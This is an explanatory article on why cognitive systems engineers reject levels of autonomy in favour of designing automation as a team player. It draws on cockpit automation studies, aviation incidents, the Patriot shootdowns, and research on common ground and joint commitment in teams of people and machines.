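# Automation as a Team Player: Coactive Design and the Case Against Levels of Autonomy

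## What are levels of autonomy, and what were they meant to do?

Levels of autonomy are steps on a scale that ranks systems by how much the machine decides and does without a person. The scale runs from a person doing everything to the machine doing everything and possibly ignoring the person. Designers of robots and other automated systems have used such scales since the late 1970s to decide how much of a job to hand over to the machine. Earlier writers called the same thing "levels of automation."

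Since about 2002, a group of researchers in cognitive systems engineering has argued that "how much autonomy?" is the wrong question to design by. Their field studies and designs work in which people and machines share the thinking (noticing, diagnosing, planning and deciding), and treats them as one system. The main critics here are David Woods, who helped to found the field; Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experienced people decide under pressure; and Jeffrey Bradshaw, Paul Feltovich, Robert Hoffman and Matthew Johnson of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Florida. In 2002, Woods and Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, advised developers to ask how automation could become a "team player" that coordinates its work with people, instead of asking who does what. De Winter and Dodou (2011) saw this as a complete rejection of half a century's practice in *Why the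 Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*.

### Fitts's list

Function allocation means dividing a job into functions and assigning each to a person or a machine. Research on it began with a 1951 report on air traffic control, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951). The US Air Navigation Development Board had paid for a plan of research into the human side of its future system, and ten psychologists under Paul Fitts of Ohio State University wrote it. They started from the idea that deciding to build any piece of equipment depends on first deciding what people and machines should each do.

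Their answer was a list of eleven items. People, they concluded, surpassed the machines of the day in six abilities:

- detecting faint light or sound
- perceiving patterns
- improvising
- storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part
- reasoning inductively
- exercising judgement

Machines did better at five things:

- responding quickly and applying great force smoothly
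- repeating routine tasks
- holding information briefly and then erasing it completely
- reasoning deductively, which includes calculation
- doing many things at once

Some of this was based on measurements. In one experiment, pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented had to level their aircraft once they could see the instruments. They took 1.55 seconds on average to begin moving the controls, and an autopilot would have responded much sooner. The group admitted that other items were little better than informed opinion.

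Human-factors engineers later nicknamed the list MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Read literally, it implies that designers should automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to the operator. A 1997 review of practitioners' opinions, which de Winter and Dodou cite, found that the list and its variants were still the most widely used technique for allocating functions.

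The 1951 report was more careful than that rule. Fitts and colleagues warned that nobody could foresee what later machines would do, and noted that costs, training and the upkeep of skills also bear on the choice. They described four possible arrangements for a future control system, which already formed a rough scale of autonomy: full automation, automation with a human monitor, automation that leaves certain critical functions to people, and human control with better data and displays. They distrusted the use of human monitors because people who watch a machine for long stretches grow bored and inattentive. They proposed instead that machines should monitor people and stop them from making dangerous mistakes.

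By 1962 Fitts was calling his list trivial and somewhat misleading. He had also recognized that if psychologists understood exactly how a person performs a function, engineers could in principle build a machine to perform it as well or better. A function may therefore be in the human column only because psychologists have yet to explain it. That column has since shrunk. In 2011, de Winter and Dodou already counted inductive reasoning by machine learning and some kinds of face recognition among the things computers could do.

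They still defend the list as a theory that explains which functions engineers have automated, though not as a method for deciding what to automate next. That defence is reasonable, since engineers do mostly automate functions that machines perform better. But it does not address how the person and the machine should work together once somebody has divided the job between them.

### Supervisory control and the ten levels

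The scale that the critics attack comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which reviewed ways of controlling undersea vehicles from a distance. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and often mechanical arms that a person operates remotely. Undersea work was very dangerous for divers, and steering a mechanical arm by hand from the surface was slow and tiring, especially in murky water. A fully autonomous robot would have avoided both problems, but nobody in the 1970s knew how to build one for such work.

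Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looked for something in between. One part of their answer was supervisory control, in which a person gives tasks to one or more machines and then monitors them, stepping in when necessary. In one example, a thesis project at their laboratory, the operator guided a mechanical arm to a nut on a bolt, had it grip, turned the gripper half a circle and recorded each position. The computer then repeated the movement. After each turn it pulled the nut outward and measured the resistance. High resistance meant the nut was still on the thread, so the arm went back, let go and turned again, until low resistance showed that the nut was free. The operator could take over at any time by pulling on the control stick, or halt everything with a stop button.

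The levels of autonomy were the other part. They set out the choices that lie between steering every movement and handing over the whole job, so that a designer could gain some of the benefit of autonomy without waiting for a fully autonomous machine. Most readers now meet them in a condensed list that gives only the computer's side. Here it is restated, with the person's share alongside:

| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
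|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Sets out all the options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Cuts the options to a few | Chooses from the shortlist and acts |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Accepts or rejects it, and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation after approval | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Allows a fixed time for objections, then acts | May veto before the time runs out |
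| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learns of the action afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports on request | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if it decides to | Hears what the computer passes on |
| 10 | Decides and does everything, ignoring the person | Has no part |

From level 2 to level 4, the computer takes over more of the work of finding and sifting options. By level 5, it can do the whole step without help. Levels 5 to 10 differ only in how much say the person has and how much the person is told about what happened.

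The original table of levels was three pages long. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, went back to it and found three columns, where the copies have one. The first described the interaction, the second listed the human's functions, and the third listed the computer's. Arrows between the second and third columns showed which function depended on which. The functions included requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the other party about it.

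To show the effect, Johnson and colleagues redrew level 6, adding the reporting functions of level 8 so that one diagram would include every element. In their version, the person requests options and the computer gets them. The person then requests a selection, the computer makes one, and once the person approves, the computer starts the action. Afterwards the person may ask what the computer did, and the computer reports, but the action doesn't depend on this exchange. The diagram shows the person and the computer each waiting for the other at certain points, and a one-line description of what the computer does leaves out almost all of this.

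The copies also dropped a restriction in Sheridan and Verplank's title, which limited the scale to decisions in "a single elemental decisive step". In the nut-and-bolt job, the computer is near the top of the scale when it decides by itself whether the nut has come free. It is at the bottom for choosing which nut to remove, because the operator decides that, so neither level describes the whole job. Over time, researchers applied the levels to whole activities and to teams of people and machines. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the published descriptions more seriously than expected.

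The two engineers also expected the human side of design to be at least as important at higher levels of the scale. They thought that more sophisticated computers would replace some human functions and place heavier demands on others, which would increase the need for good interaction between person and computer.

### The revision of 2000

Two decades later, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) revised the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They separated four kinds of function that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the action. Each function has its own scale from fully manual to fully automatic, and a system can be at a different level on each.

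A hypothetical aid for air traffic controllers might track every aircraft by radar and project their paths with no human help, which would put it high on the first two scales. When two paths cross, it might suggest a turn, which would put it near the middle of the third scale, for decisions. The controller would still speak to the pilot, so the aid would be at the bottom of the fourth scale. A designer who had to give this aid a single number between 1 and 10 would have to average its levels on the four scales, or pick one and ignore the rest.

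The three also advised designers to choose a level by first asking how it would affect the performance of the people involved, and then weighing such matters as the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. They offered the model because, as they put it, automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it, and can require new coordination from the operator. So by 2000 the best-known defenders of levels had accepted a point their critics often make. The two camps disagree about whether any set of scales can capture that coordination. Johnson and colleagues think that none can, because scales leave out how each party depends on the other.

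The paper also had a less intended effect, because later authors have tended to copy its shortened reprint of the ten levels, which leaves out the human column and the arrows.

### Two senses of autonomy, and adjusting it at run time

One problem with any such scale is that "autonomy" has two everyday meanings, which Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) distinguish in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*. The first is self-sufficiency, or what a machine can do without help. French speakers use this sense when they call a person who can live without help *autonome*. The second is self-directedness, or how free the machine is from outside control. A region is autonomous in this sense when outsiders do not govern it.

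A Roomba, the small robot vacuum cleaner, is self-sufficient at its one job because it can clean a room without assistance. NASA's early Mars rovers were more self-sufficient than self-directed. They were capable of more independent action than NASA allowed, but a sizeable team of engineers directed them closely because a failure would have been so serious. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. They call the opposite error over-trust, in which people give a machine the freedom to act in a situation beyond its abilities. On their account, the designer's task is to raise capability and freedom together. A single level of autonomy gives little help with that because it does not show which of the two has changed.

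The right balance also shifts during a job. A robot that copes well in an open corridor may need close direction in a cluttered room, and an operator with time to spare may be overloaded ten minutes later. An allocation fixed in advance cannot adapt to these changes. In the 1990s and after, researchers therefore turned to adjustable autonomy, which means changing which decisions the machine may take by itself while the system is running. Much the same idea is also called sliding autonomy, dynamic task allocation or adaptive automation, among other names. All of these approaches keep the scale and add a way of moving along it. They mostly adjust the machine's self-directedness, since its abilities stay the same and only its permissions change.

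Someone or something has to decide when a system changes its level of autonomy. *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, by Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues, describes a robot system built at Brigham Young University in which the human operator set the level, and each level allowed the robot a different amount of self-direction. Other designers let software change the level, or let either the person or the software start the change. This last approach is mixed-initiative interaction, in which person and machine work in parallel and each contributes what it does best at the moment.

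Moving along the scale turned out to create extra work. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues (1997), in *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction*, studied tasks in which a robot alternates between acting autonomously and being controlled by a person. When the robot got control back, it had no record of how the person had changed the surroundings or which parts of the task were already finished. If it then resumes its old plan, it may repeat a step or reach for something that is no longer there.

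## What went wrong when automation joined human work?

The NASA robots resumed work without knowing what people had changed, whereas airline pilots often did not know what their automation had changed. In the 1980s, airlines began flying "glass cockpit" aircraft, named for the computer screens that replaced many of the dials. A flight management computer on these aircraft can follow a programmed route from shortly after takeoff until after landing. The equipment was reliable, but pilots often lost track of what it was doing. Much of the evidence that automation needs to be a team player comes from studies of how this happened.

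### Surprises on the flight deck

Earl Wiener's *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (1989) reported a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The pilots liked the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload, their errors and their ability to manage the flight. Among those with more than a year on the 757, about 55% agreed that the automation still surprised them. About 20% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. A mode is a setting that determines which target the autopilot follows, such as an altitude, a heading or a rate of descent.

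Wiener found that pilots in glass cockpits most often asked three questions about the automation: what is it doing, why did it do that, and what will it do next? In 2000, Randy Mumaw of Boeing took a version of the first as the title of a talk on automation confusion, *What's it doing now?*

Ratings like Wiener's do not show what the surprises were, so Nadine Sarter and David Woods sent a questionnaire asking 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline to describe them (*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, 1993). The 135 who replied had flown the aircraft for 944 hours on average. Thirty-eight of their reports concerned how the computer calculated and followed a descent path, and another 28 concerned mode changes that no pilot had commanded. For example, if a climb or descent is so steep that the airspeed leaves its permitted range, the system drops the vertical speed the pilot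 chose and switches to another mode. The aircraft may then climb or descend at a very different rate.

In one incident, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew did so but left the old altitude in the flight computer. The aircraft then flew level past the point where it should have started down, and its speed fell from 280 knots to 190. By the time the pilots had worked out the cause and begun to descend, the aircraft was above its programmed path. To return to the path, the computer commanded a descent of 6,000 feet per minute, which set off an alert at air traffic control and raised the speed to the aircraft's limit. Nothing had broken, but the computer was using an altitude the crew no longer had in mind, and they found out only when the aircraft failed to descend.

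Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews of experienced pilots training to fly the 737-300 during fifteen simulator sessions. The crews soon learned the standard procedures, but many still had gaps in their understanding in the last sessions. A pilot who could describe what the automatic throttles did in a normal takeoff might have trouble applying that knowledge to an aborted one. The survey could not show how common surprises were, because only 15% of the pilots had replied and the questionnaire had asked specifically for problems. But the simulator sessions revealed the same kinds of difficulty without relying on pilots to report them.

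Sarter and Woods found that trouble in automated cockpits frequently arose when pilots moved gradually up or down through the levels of automation and lost track of which modes and targets were active. Discussions of these cockpits often focused instead on the switch from automatic to manual flight. Pilots made most of the gradual moves during climb and descent, when they were already busy. Wiener had coined the term "clumsy automation" for technology that helps most when there is little to do and adds work when there is a lot. Adjustable autonomy can be clumsy in the same way, since each extra level is one more thing to choose and keep track of.

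Experience with automation does help. Hutchins, Holder and Hayward, in *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, repeated part of Wiener's survey in 1998 with Boeing 757 and 767 pilots at another airline, and received 562 usable replies. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral, the pilots agreed most strongly (3.84) that automation helped them do their job. Those with more hours in automated aircraft reported fewer surprises. But the pilots averaged about 2,650 hours on the two aircraft, and as a group they still tended to agree that the automation surprised them (3.37). Some also seemed to believe that the automation worked well but not to know why. In interviews for a related study, pilots sometimes called the automation "magic".

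The problem persisted in newer aircraft. Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, ran full simulated flights on the Airbus A320, one of the most automated airliners of its time. Pilots still made mode errors, giving an instruction suited to one mode while the system was in another. There also seemed to be more situations in which a pilot could step in too late, or not at all, when the system did something undesirable. Sarter and Woods thought that greater autonomy and tighter links between the aircraft's systems might explain this.

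Woods and Sarter (1998) gave a general account of what they called automation surprises in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*. Surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the crew has gaps in its understanding of how the automation works, and the displays give weak feedback about what the automation is doing and will do next. Crews usually noticed the problem from the aircraft's movement rather than the displays, for instance when the aircraft flew through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. Noticing this late can leave too little time to recover in an emergency.

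### An autopilot at its limit

A near-disaster in 1985 shows how automation can hide a problem by compensating for it. A China Airlines Boeing 747SP flying from Taipei to Los Angeles was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outermost right engine lost thrust. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed what followed in its 1986 accident report.

The aircraft had more thrust on the left than on the right, so it tended to turn and roll to the right. Pilots normally counter this with the rudder, but the autopilot could not use the rudder and the captain did not apply it. The autopilot kept the wings nearly level by turning the control wheel to the left. It was also holding altitude, and with less thrust the aircraft lost speed.

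While the crew tried to restore power, the autopilot reached the limit of its correction and the aircraft began to roll to the right. The captain, worried about the falling speed, disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose by hand. The aircraft was already rolling when he took over, with no rudder applied to counter the uneven thrust. It rolled over and dived into cloud, falling more than 30,000 feet before the crew regained control at about 9,500 feet. The aircraft landed in San Francisco, badly damaged, with two people seriously injured.

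The Safety Board blamed the captain, who had concentrated on the engine and failed to monitor the flight instruments. It listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing cause. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman diagnosed such events differently in a 1990 paper. The paper's title attributes the problem with automation to "inappropriate feedback and interaction", not "over-automation". On this view, an autopilot may do as much as its designers like, as long as it keeps the crew informed.

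Woods and Sarter built on Norman's argument by pointing out that a good human copilot would mention that keeping the aircraft steady was taking more and more effort. Even if the copilot said nothing, the captain might notice the effort and ask about it. When automation compensates without reporting or showing its effort, the crew may not learn of the trouble until it can no longer keep the aircraft steady. Woods calls this "strong, silent" automation. It can change the situation a great deal on its own, but it provides too little information for people to anticipate what it will do or work with it.

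The autopilot can be called silent even though the instruments showed the roll and the control wheel was turned to the left. Woods and Sarter argue that data can be present without being observable, and their test for a display is whether it helps people notice more than they were looking for. The captain was looking at the engine and the airspeed, and the displays did not draw his attention to how hard the autopilot was working. We still can't tell from the accident whether Norman's diagnosis or the Safety Board's is right, because either a more attentive captain or an autopilot that gave a clear warning as it approached its limit would probably have prevented the dive.

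Such a warning is hard to design. Woods and Sarter noted that a simple alarm often sounds too early or too late, while a signal that sounds whenever the automation acts soon becomes a nuisance. They recommended feedback that grows stronger in stages as the automation nears its limit. To build it, designers would need to define when a system is having trouble but has not yet failed, which varies with the situation.

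Automation itself can also erode operators' skills, a problem that Norman's diagnosis leaves out and better feedback would not solve. Bainbridge (1983), in a paper on the ironies of automation, observed that physical skills deteriorate when people do not use them, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring an automated process may have become an inexperienced one. If that person takes over, clumsy corrections can make the process swing back and forth around its target. The operator then has to work out whether the original fault or the corrections caused the swings. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's first irony, that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution becomes.

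### The substitution myth

Many of these designs rested on the assumption that a machine can take over a human activity and leave the rest of the work unchanged, which critics call the substitution myth. Bradshaw and colleagues explain that automating part of a job also creates new ways for people and machines to depend on each other. For example, the flight computer took over much of the steering, but pilots now had to program it, monitor it and remember which of their earlier entries were still in force. In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener concluded that such cockpits required less physical work but a great deal of planning, choosing and monitoring.

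Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings set the promised benefits of automation against its observed effects in a 1997 handbook chapter. *Pitfalls of Automation* (2011) lists several of the same contrasts. The main ones are:

| Promised benefit | Observed effect |
|---|---|
| The same work, with better results | People's roles and ways of working change |
| Less work for the operator | New kinds of mental work, often at the busiest times |
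| Attention stays on what matters | More activities and changes to keep track of |
| The operator needs to know less | The operator needs new knowledge and skills |
| Fewer errors | New kinds of error |

The evidence for these effects is uneven. Airline training departments provided good evidence for the claim about knowledge. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they did not have enough time to teach the new systems. Some taught a basic set of modes and left pilots to learn the rest, including the hardest parts, on regular flights after training. Yet airlines were under pressure to shorten training, partly because people expected automation to reduce the need for expertise.

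Automation can introduce new kinds of error even as the total number of errors falls, and the surveys did not measure the total. When Hutchins and colleagues asked pilots whether they made fewer errors with automation, the average answer was almost exactly neutral (3.02).

Critics also apply the substitution myth to the Patriot, a US Army system that detects and shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. On 23 March, the system classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as a missile that homes in on radar. The battery received no signal identifying the aircraft as friendly, and the crew had very little time to decide before they fired. On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist.

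The Army had automated much of target detection and classification and kept people to supervise. That arrangement resembles the middle of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the person can approve or veto what the computer proposes. But an operator can use a veto well only with enough time, training and information to recognize a mistake. Unlike the 747's silent autopilot, the Patriot gave its crew a definite but wrong classification, with little to help them judge how far to trust it. More messages of the same kind would not have helped. The shootdowns also had causes besides automation, including the missing identification signal and the crews' training, so they are weak evidence about any single factor.

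### How much can accidents show?

Accidents strongly influenced this debate. David Learmount, an aviation journalist, reported that the 1994 crash of a China Airlines Airbus at Nagoya, Japan, finally prompted the US Federal Aviation Administration to review how crews work with automated flight decks. The pilot had tried to overcome the autopilot by force. The review also cited the 1995 crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. Investigators later discovered that the flight computer and the pilots' charts used different naming conventions for points on the route.

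Cases like these show that a kind of failure can happen and how it unfolds, but not how often it happens, because investigators choose cases that ended badly. When an autopilot silently corrects for a weak engine and the crew deals with the problem in time, nobody writes an accident report. The cases also don't show whether the same flights would have been safer with less automation. Sherry, Polson and Feary (2001), in *Five Common Design Errors and How to Avoid Them*, credited flight-deck automation with helping to improve safety, though they agreed that it had increased pilots' mental workload.

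The same bias can also count against people, because accident counts leave out the flights that people saved. Accident analyses of the 1990s attributed about 70 to 75% of aviation mishaps partly to human performance, and some readers concluded that designers should remove the human.

Woods and Sarter described their evidence as a funnel. In realistic simulations, observers could see a variety of coordination problems directly. The same problems occurred now and then on regular flights, usually without serious consequences, and in a few cases they contributed to an accident or a near miss. This range of evidence is a good answer to the charge that the critics built a theory out of a handful of disasters.

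They also argued that accidents were rare because skilled crews compensated for poor design, and because serious trouble required several things to go wrong at once, such as fatigue, weak teamwork and an unusual flight. This is plausible, and training departments did describe many such workarounds. But it is hard to test with accident records, since a safe flight fits the explanation as well as a crash does. A better test would compare how similar crews perform using the same automation with and without improved feedback. The flight-deck studies show that coordination breakdowns are real and recur across several aircraft, but not that automation made flying more dangerous overall.

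### The remedies of 2002

Two papers in 2002 turned these findings into advice for designers. In one, *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argued that many human-machine systems work adequately only because resourceful people make up for machines that communicate poorly. They asked designers to build in observability and directability from the start. Observability means that users can see what the automation is doing and will do next, in relation to the process it controls. Directability means that they can redirect it smoothly when they see a need to step in.

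An incident from the 737 survey shows why observability is not enough. During a final descent, air traffic control suddenly told a crew to hold their altitude and turn left. The pilots understood the instruction and knew that the aircraft was in its approach mode. They tried to select an altitude mode and a heading mode, but neither would engage. Close to the ground and short of time, they turned off all the automatic flight systems because they found no other way to change what the automation was doing.

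Woods and Sarter had already criticized designs that make people choose between leaving the whole job to the machine and taking it over entirely. A machine doing the whole job doesn't benefit from what the person knows, and a person who takes over, usually when things are already going wrong, loses the machine's help. Woods and Sarter wanted users to be able to change part of what the automation was doing while it carried on with the rest. How much detail people should control depends on the situation, so a designer cannot choose one level of control for every case.

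In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, a paper on function allocation, Dekker and Woods (2002) argued that designers should ask how to make people and machines "get along together" instead of who does what. Automation changes the work itself and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. Lists like Fitts's miss this because they treat automation as a matter of how much work to move from one column to the other, so refining them cannot improve coordination.

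The 747 over the Pacific illustrates their point. The division of labour was clear, with the autopilot holding the altitude and keeping the wings level while the crew dealt with the engine. But the two jobs affected each other. The loss of thrust was using up the autopilot's ability to keep the wings level, and the captain needed to know this before he disconnected it. A designer could have assigned every function on the flight deck to whichever of the crew or the automation performed it better, and still have provided no way to tell him.

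## What must a machine do to be a team player?

To understand how people and machines can get along, we need an account of what people do when they work well together. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) builds its account on the work of Herbert Clark, a Stanford psychologist who had described how much coordination two people need just to have a conversation.

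The first example is an exchange between two anaesthetists during a brain operation. The patient's heart had slowed, and the junior doctor had overcorrected slightly. The senior doctor came back into the room, found the heart racing, and remarked, "Nice and tachycardic," meaning fast. The junior doctor replied that this was better than "nice and bradycardic", meaning slow. An outsider would have learned almost nothing from those few words, but they corrected the senior doctor's understanding of what had happened, and the two could start looking for why the heart had slowed.

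Later in 2004, the same researchers and Robert Hoffman turned their analysis into ten challenges for building automation that works closely with people.

### Joint activity

In joint activity, the parties intend to work together and coordinate an extended set of actions, so that what each does depends on what the others do. Two musicians who play the same piece in different rooms are working in parallel rather than jointly, as are two researchers who each write half a paper and then join the halves. Woods made the same point in 2002: "It's not cooperation if either you do it all or I do it all." An autopilot that the crew can only leave alone or switch off does not allow cooperation in this sense.

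One of the four requirements for joint activity is the Basic Compact, the often tacit agreement to work together, keep coordinating and signal before dropping out. People who enter a Compact accept that they will sometimes put off their own short-term goals and that they will repair misunderstandings they notice. Klein and colleagues illustrate this with a two-car convoy, adapted from Cohen and Levesque's *Teamwork* (1991). Bob does not know the way home from a party, so he will follow Alice. Alice now has to slow down, stay out of gaps that only one car can use, and pass up a shortcut that would be hard to follow. If a friend arranged the convoy and neither driver is sure that the other agreed to it, small events can break it up. Bob may see Alice take several side streets, decide that she is lost and leave, or Alice may see Bob make one wrong turn and decide that he now knows his way.

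The parties must also be mutually predictable, because people can plan their own actions only if they can roughly predict what the others will do and how long it will take. They must be mutually directable, meaning each can deliberately adjust what the others are doing as conditions change.

The last requirement is common ground, meaning the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share. In a relay race, the arriving runner shouts "stick" and the next runner reaches back for the baton. Without common ground, the arriving runner would have to shout a full sentence. Some common ground comes from training and past acquaintance, some from what has happened since the work began, and some from the visible state of the work, such as the pieces on a chessboard. The parties need a fair idea of each other's roles, skills and goals, and of how busy or tired the others are, but they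 do not all need to know the same things.

Klein and colleagues warned that conversation is an imperfect model of joint activity, since it needs little precise timing and usually has no leader. They therefore also studied relay races, high-school football coaching and road traffic. Traffic fits their definition least well. Drivers depend on each other and signal constantly, but they have not agreed to produce anything together, and Cohen and Levesque had used ordinary traffic as their example of coordination without teamwork. Klein and colleagues include it because drivers accept common rules so that each can get home safely. This stretches the idea of intending to work together, but it also suggests that strangers can coordinate at high speed with a very limited agreement if the conventions are clear. That is encouraging for machines that cannot manage a fuller agreement.

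### How common ground breaks down

In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) distinguish uttering words from contributing to a conversation, which also requires some evidence that the listener understood, such as a nod or a relevant answer. Speakers do not yet have this evidence when they say something, so people have to update their common ground from moment to moment.

Clark describes the listener's part as a ladder with four rungs: attending to a signal, perceiving its content, understanding it and acting on it. Evidence that a listener has reached one rung is also evidence that they have reached the rungs below it. If a colleague acts correctly on an email, they have almost certainly read it. The reverse inference is risky, because an email's arrival does not show that anybody understood it.

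Klein and colleagues found one kind of breakdown so often that they called it fundamental. One person wrongly believes that a second person knows something. The second person does not know that the information is needed, so they do not ask for it, and the first takes the lack of questions as confirmation. From then on, the first person misreads what the second says and does, and the error grows until something happens that makes no sense to one of them.

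In one flight simulation, researchers gave an airline crew a fuel leak in one wing. The crew suspected a faulty gauge. The captain reasoned that a real leak would make the wing lighter and change how the aircraft handled, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, "Are you having any trouble?" The first officer said no, and the crew took another ten minutes to establish that the leak was real. When they watched the recording afterwards, the first officer explained that the aircraft had been handling badly. But he had been able to keep it level and had assumed the others knew about the leak, so he thought the captain was asking whether he could control the aircraft.

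This case complicates the contrast that Woods and Sarter drew between a silent autopilot and a good human copilot. Like the autopilot, the first officer compensated for a growing imbalance without mentioning it. People are not reliably good team players either, though the captain could at least ask the first officer.

Klein and colleagues think that such breakdowns are inevitable, because people keep seeing different information and interpreting it differently. Teams can brief each other beforehand, pass on changes that a colleague has missed, and watch for signs that somebody has a different understanding of the situation. Klein and colleagues doubt that routine reporting back helps much. In one of their cases, a speaker asked an assistant to send a colleague the "presentation" from an earlier talk, meaning the slides and the handouts for an exercise. The assistant sent only the slides and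 saw no reason to check, since the word seemed clear to her. The speaker discovered the mistake the day before the colleague's flight, after noticing that the colleague still had a surprising amount of work to do. The assistant would probably have sent the handouts too if the speaker had explained that the purpose was to repeat the whole session.

Technology can also remove the evidence people use to tell what their teammates have noticed. During a US Army exercise, a brigade's staff shared a large map display meant to give everyone the same picture of the battlefield. When a critical event appeared on it, the commander noticed but could not tell from the display whether one of his staff had seen it too. He did an aide's job himself and radioed the man to point it out.

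### Machines that share intentions

Computer scientists had already been working on teamwork from another direction. Their subject was the software agent, a program that chooses actions towards a goal, and they wanted to know what it means for several agents to intend something together. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, gave a definition in formal logic. Two agents are jointly committed to a goal when three conditions hold:

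- They mutually believe that they have not yet achieved it.
- They mutually believe that both want to achieve it.
- Until they mutually believe that the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer worth pursuing, they mutually believe that each holds it at least as a "weak goal".

A belief is mutual when each agent holds it, believes that the other holds it, and so on without end. An agent has a weak goal if it is still pursuing the goal, or if it has privately discovered that the goal is achieved or impossible and is trying to let the other agent know.

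The third condition keeps the convoy together. Suppose Alice realizes that she doesn't know where Bob lives. If the drivers had only individual intentions, she could drop hers and drive away without telling him. Under a joint commitment, she loses the goal of leading Bob home but gains the goal of letting him know that she can't. Levesque and colleagues proved that this follows from their definition, provided she continues to believe that she can't lead him home. They had in effect derived one clause of the Basic Compact, the duty to signal before dropping out.

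Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California built the theory into working software. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* describes simulated helicopter pilots for military training exercises. In the first version, programmers wrote separate coordination rules for each situation. In one run, the commander finished fighting and flew home, leaving the rest of the company at the battle position. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside and the others waited indefinitely for its report. Each repair fixed only one failure, and new failures kept appearing.

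Tambe then gave the pilots a general model of teamwork called STEAM. An agent that found a reason to end a team task had to tell the others first, and the team could reassign a lost member's role. Almost all the earlier failures disappeared in benchmark runs. The same 283 rules also worked, without additions, for a different mission with transport helicopters.

Constant messages would have swamped the team, so STEAM included a rule for deciding when to send one. An agent sends a message if

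τ × C<sub>mt</sub> > C<sub>c</sub>

where τ is the probability that its teammates do not already know the fact, C<sub>mt</sub> is the cost of the team falling out of step, and C<sub>c</sub> is the cost of the message. In good visibility, pilots did not announce each point they passed on the route, since the others could see it too. In poor visibility they did. Tambe compared three versions of a four-helicopter team under six sets of conditions. The version that used the rule completed its mission every time. A version that always communicated also succeeded, but sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. A version that seldom communicated saved messages and failed the mission.

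These results show that a machine can keep part of a Basic Compact with other machines, with reasonable overhead. But the STEAM agents had advantages that a person and a machine working together lack. They all ran the same teamwork rules and exchanged messages in a fixed format. The estimate of τ relied on agents in the same place sensing the same things, an assumption the brigade commander could not make about his staff. Tambe also left negotiation for later work, so a leader chose the plan and the others conformed. People do not label their intentions in a form that software can read, and they sometimes change the goal halfway through.

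### From the Compact to shared plans

The ten challenges address what these models left open. The first is the Basic Compact, which requires an agent to accept the joint goals and its own role, help maintain common ground, and signal when it can't or won't continue. Software like STEAM could already send that signal. Accepting a person's goal is harder, because the agent has to understand what the goal is. Klein and colleagues give the example of a website that provides driving directions. It could offer the fastest or shortest route, but a traveller might want the least confusing one. That depends on which streets the traveller knows and which landmarks they would recognize, and the service had no way to find this out in 2004.

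The second challenge is to model the other participants adequately. An agent should be able to tell whether its partners are having trouble and how they have adapted to a disruption. A simulator study by Sarter and Woods shows what can happen when a machine lacks such a model. Pilots entered altitude limits for a descent, and air traffic control then switched the landing to the parallel runway. A human colleague would have known that the limits still applied, but the flight computer deleted them when the pilot entered the new runway. The only sign was that two indications disappeared from the displays. Of 18 experienced pilots, four never noticed or understood what the computer had done, and 12 of the other 14 noticed too late to keep the aircraft within the limits. The shared-intention models came closest to a remedy, but they worked only between machines.

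The third challenge is mutual predictability. An agent must act in ways that people can anticipate and must be able to anticipate what they will do. Klein and colleagues saw a conflict between predictability and adaptability. People readily trust a simple mechanism when they can see how it works, but an agent that adapts to circumstances is more capable and harder to predict. For example, if a control screen rearranges itself when the operator seems busy, an operator under pressure may find that the fault list has moved. If the agent also adapts to its operator's habits, the operator may hesitate to change them because the machine might adjust again.

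Adaptability and predictability do conflict, though less absolutely than it sounds. Human colleagues adapt all the time and remain predictable to people who understand their purpose. A passenger is not surprised when a driver swerves around a pothole that both of them have seen. An adaptive machine could be predictable in the same way if people could see what it was responding to, but watching for this would take some of their attention.

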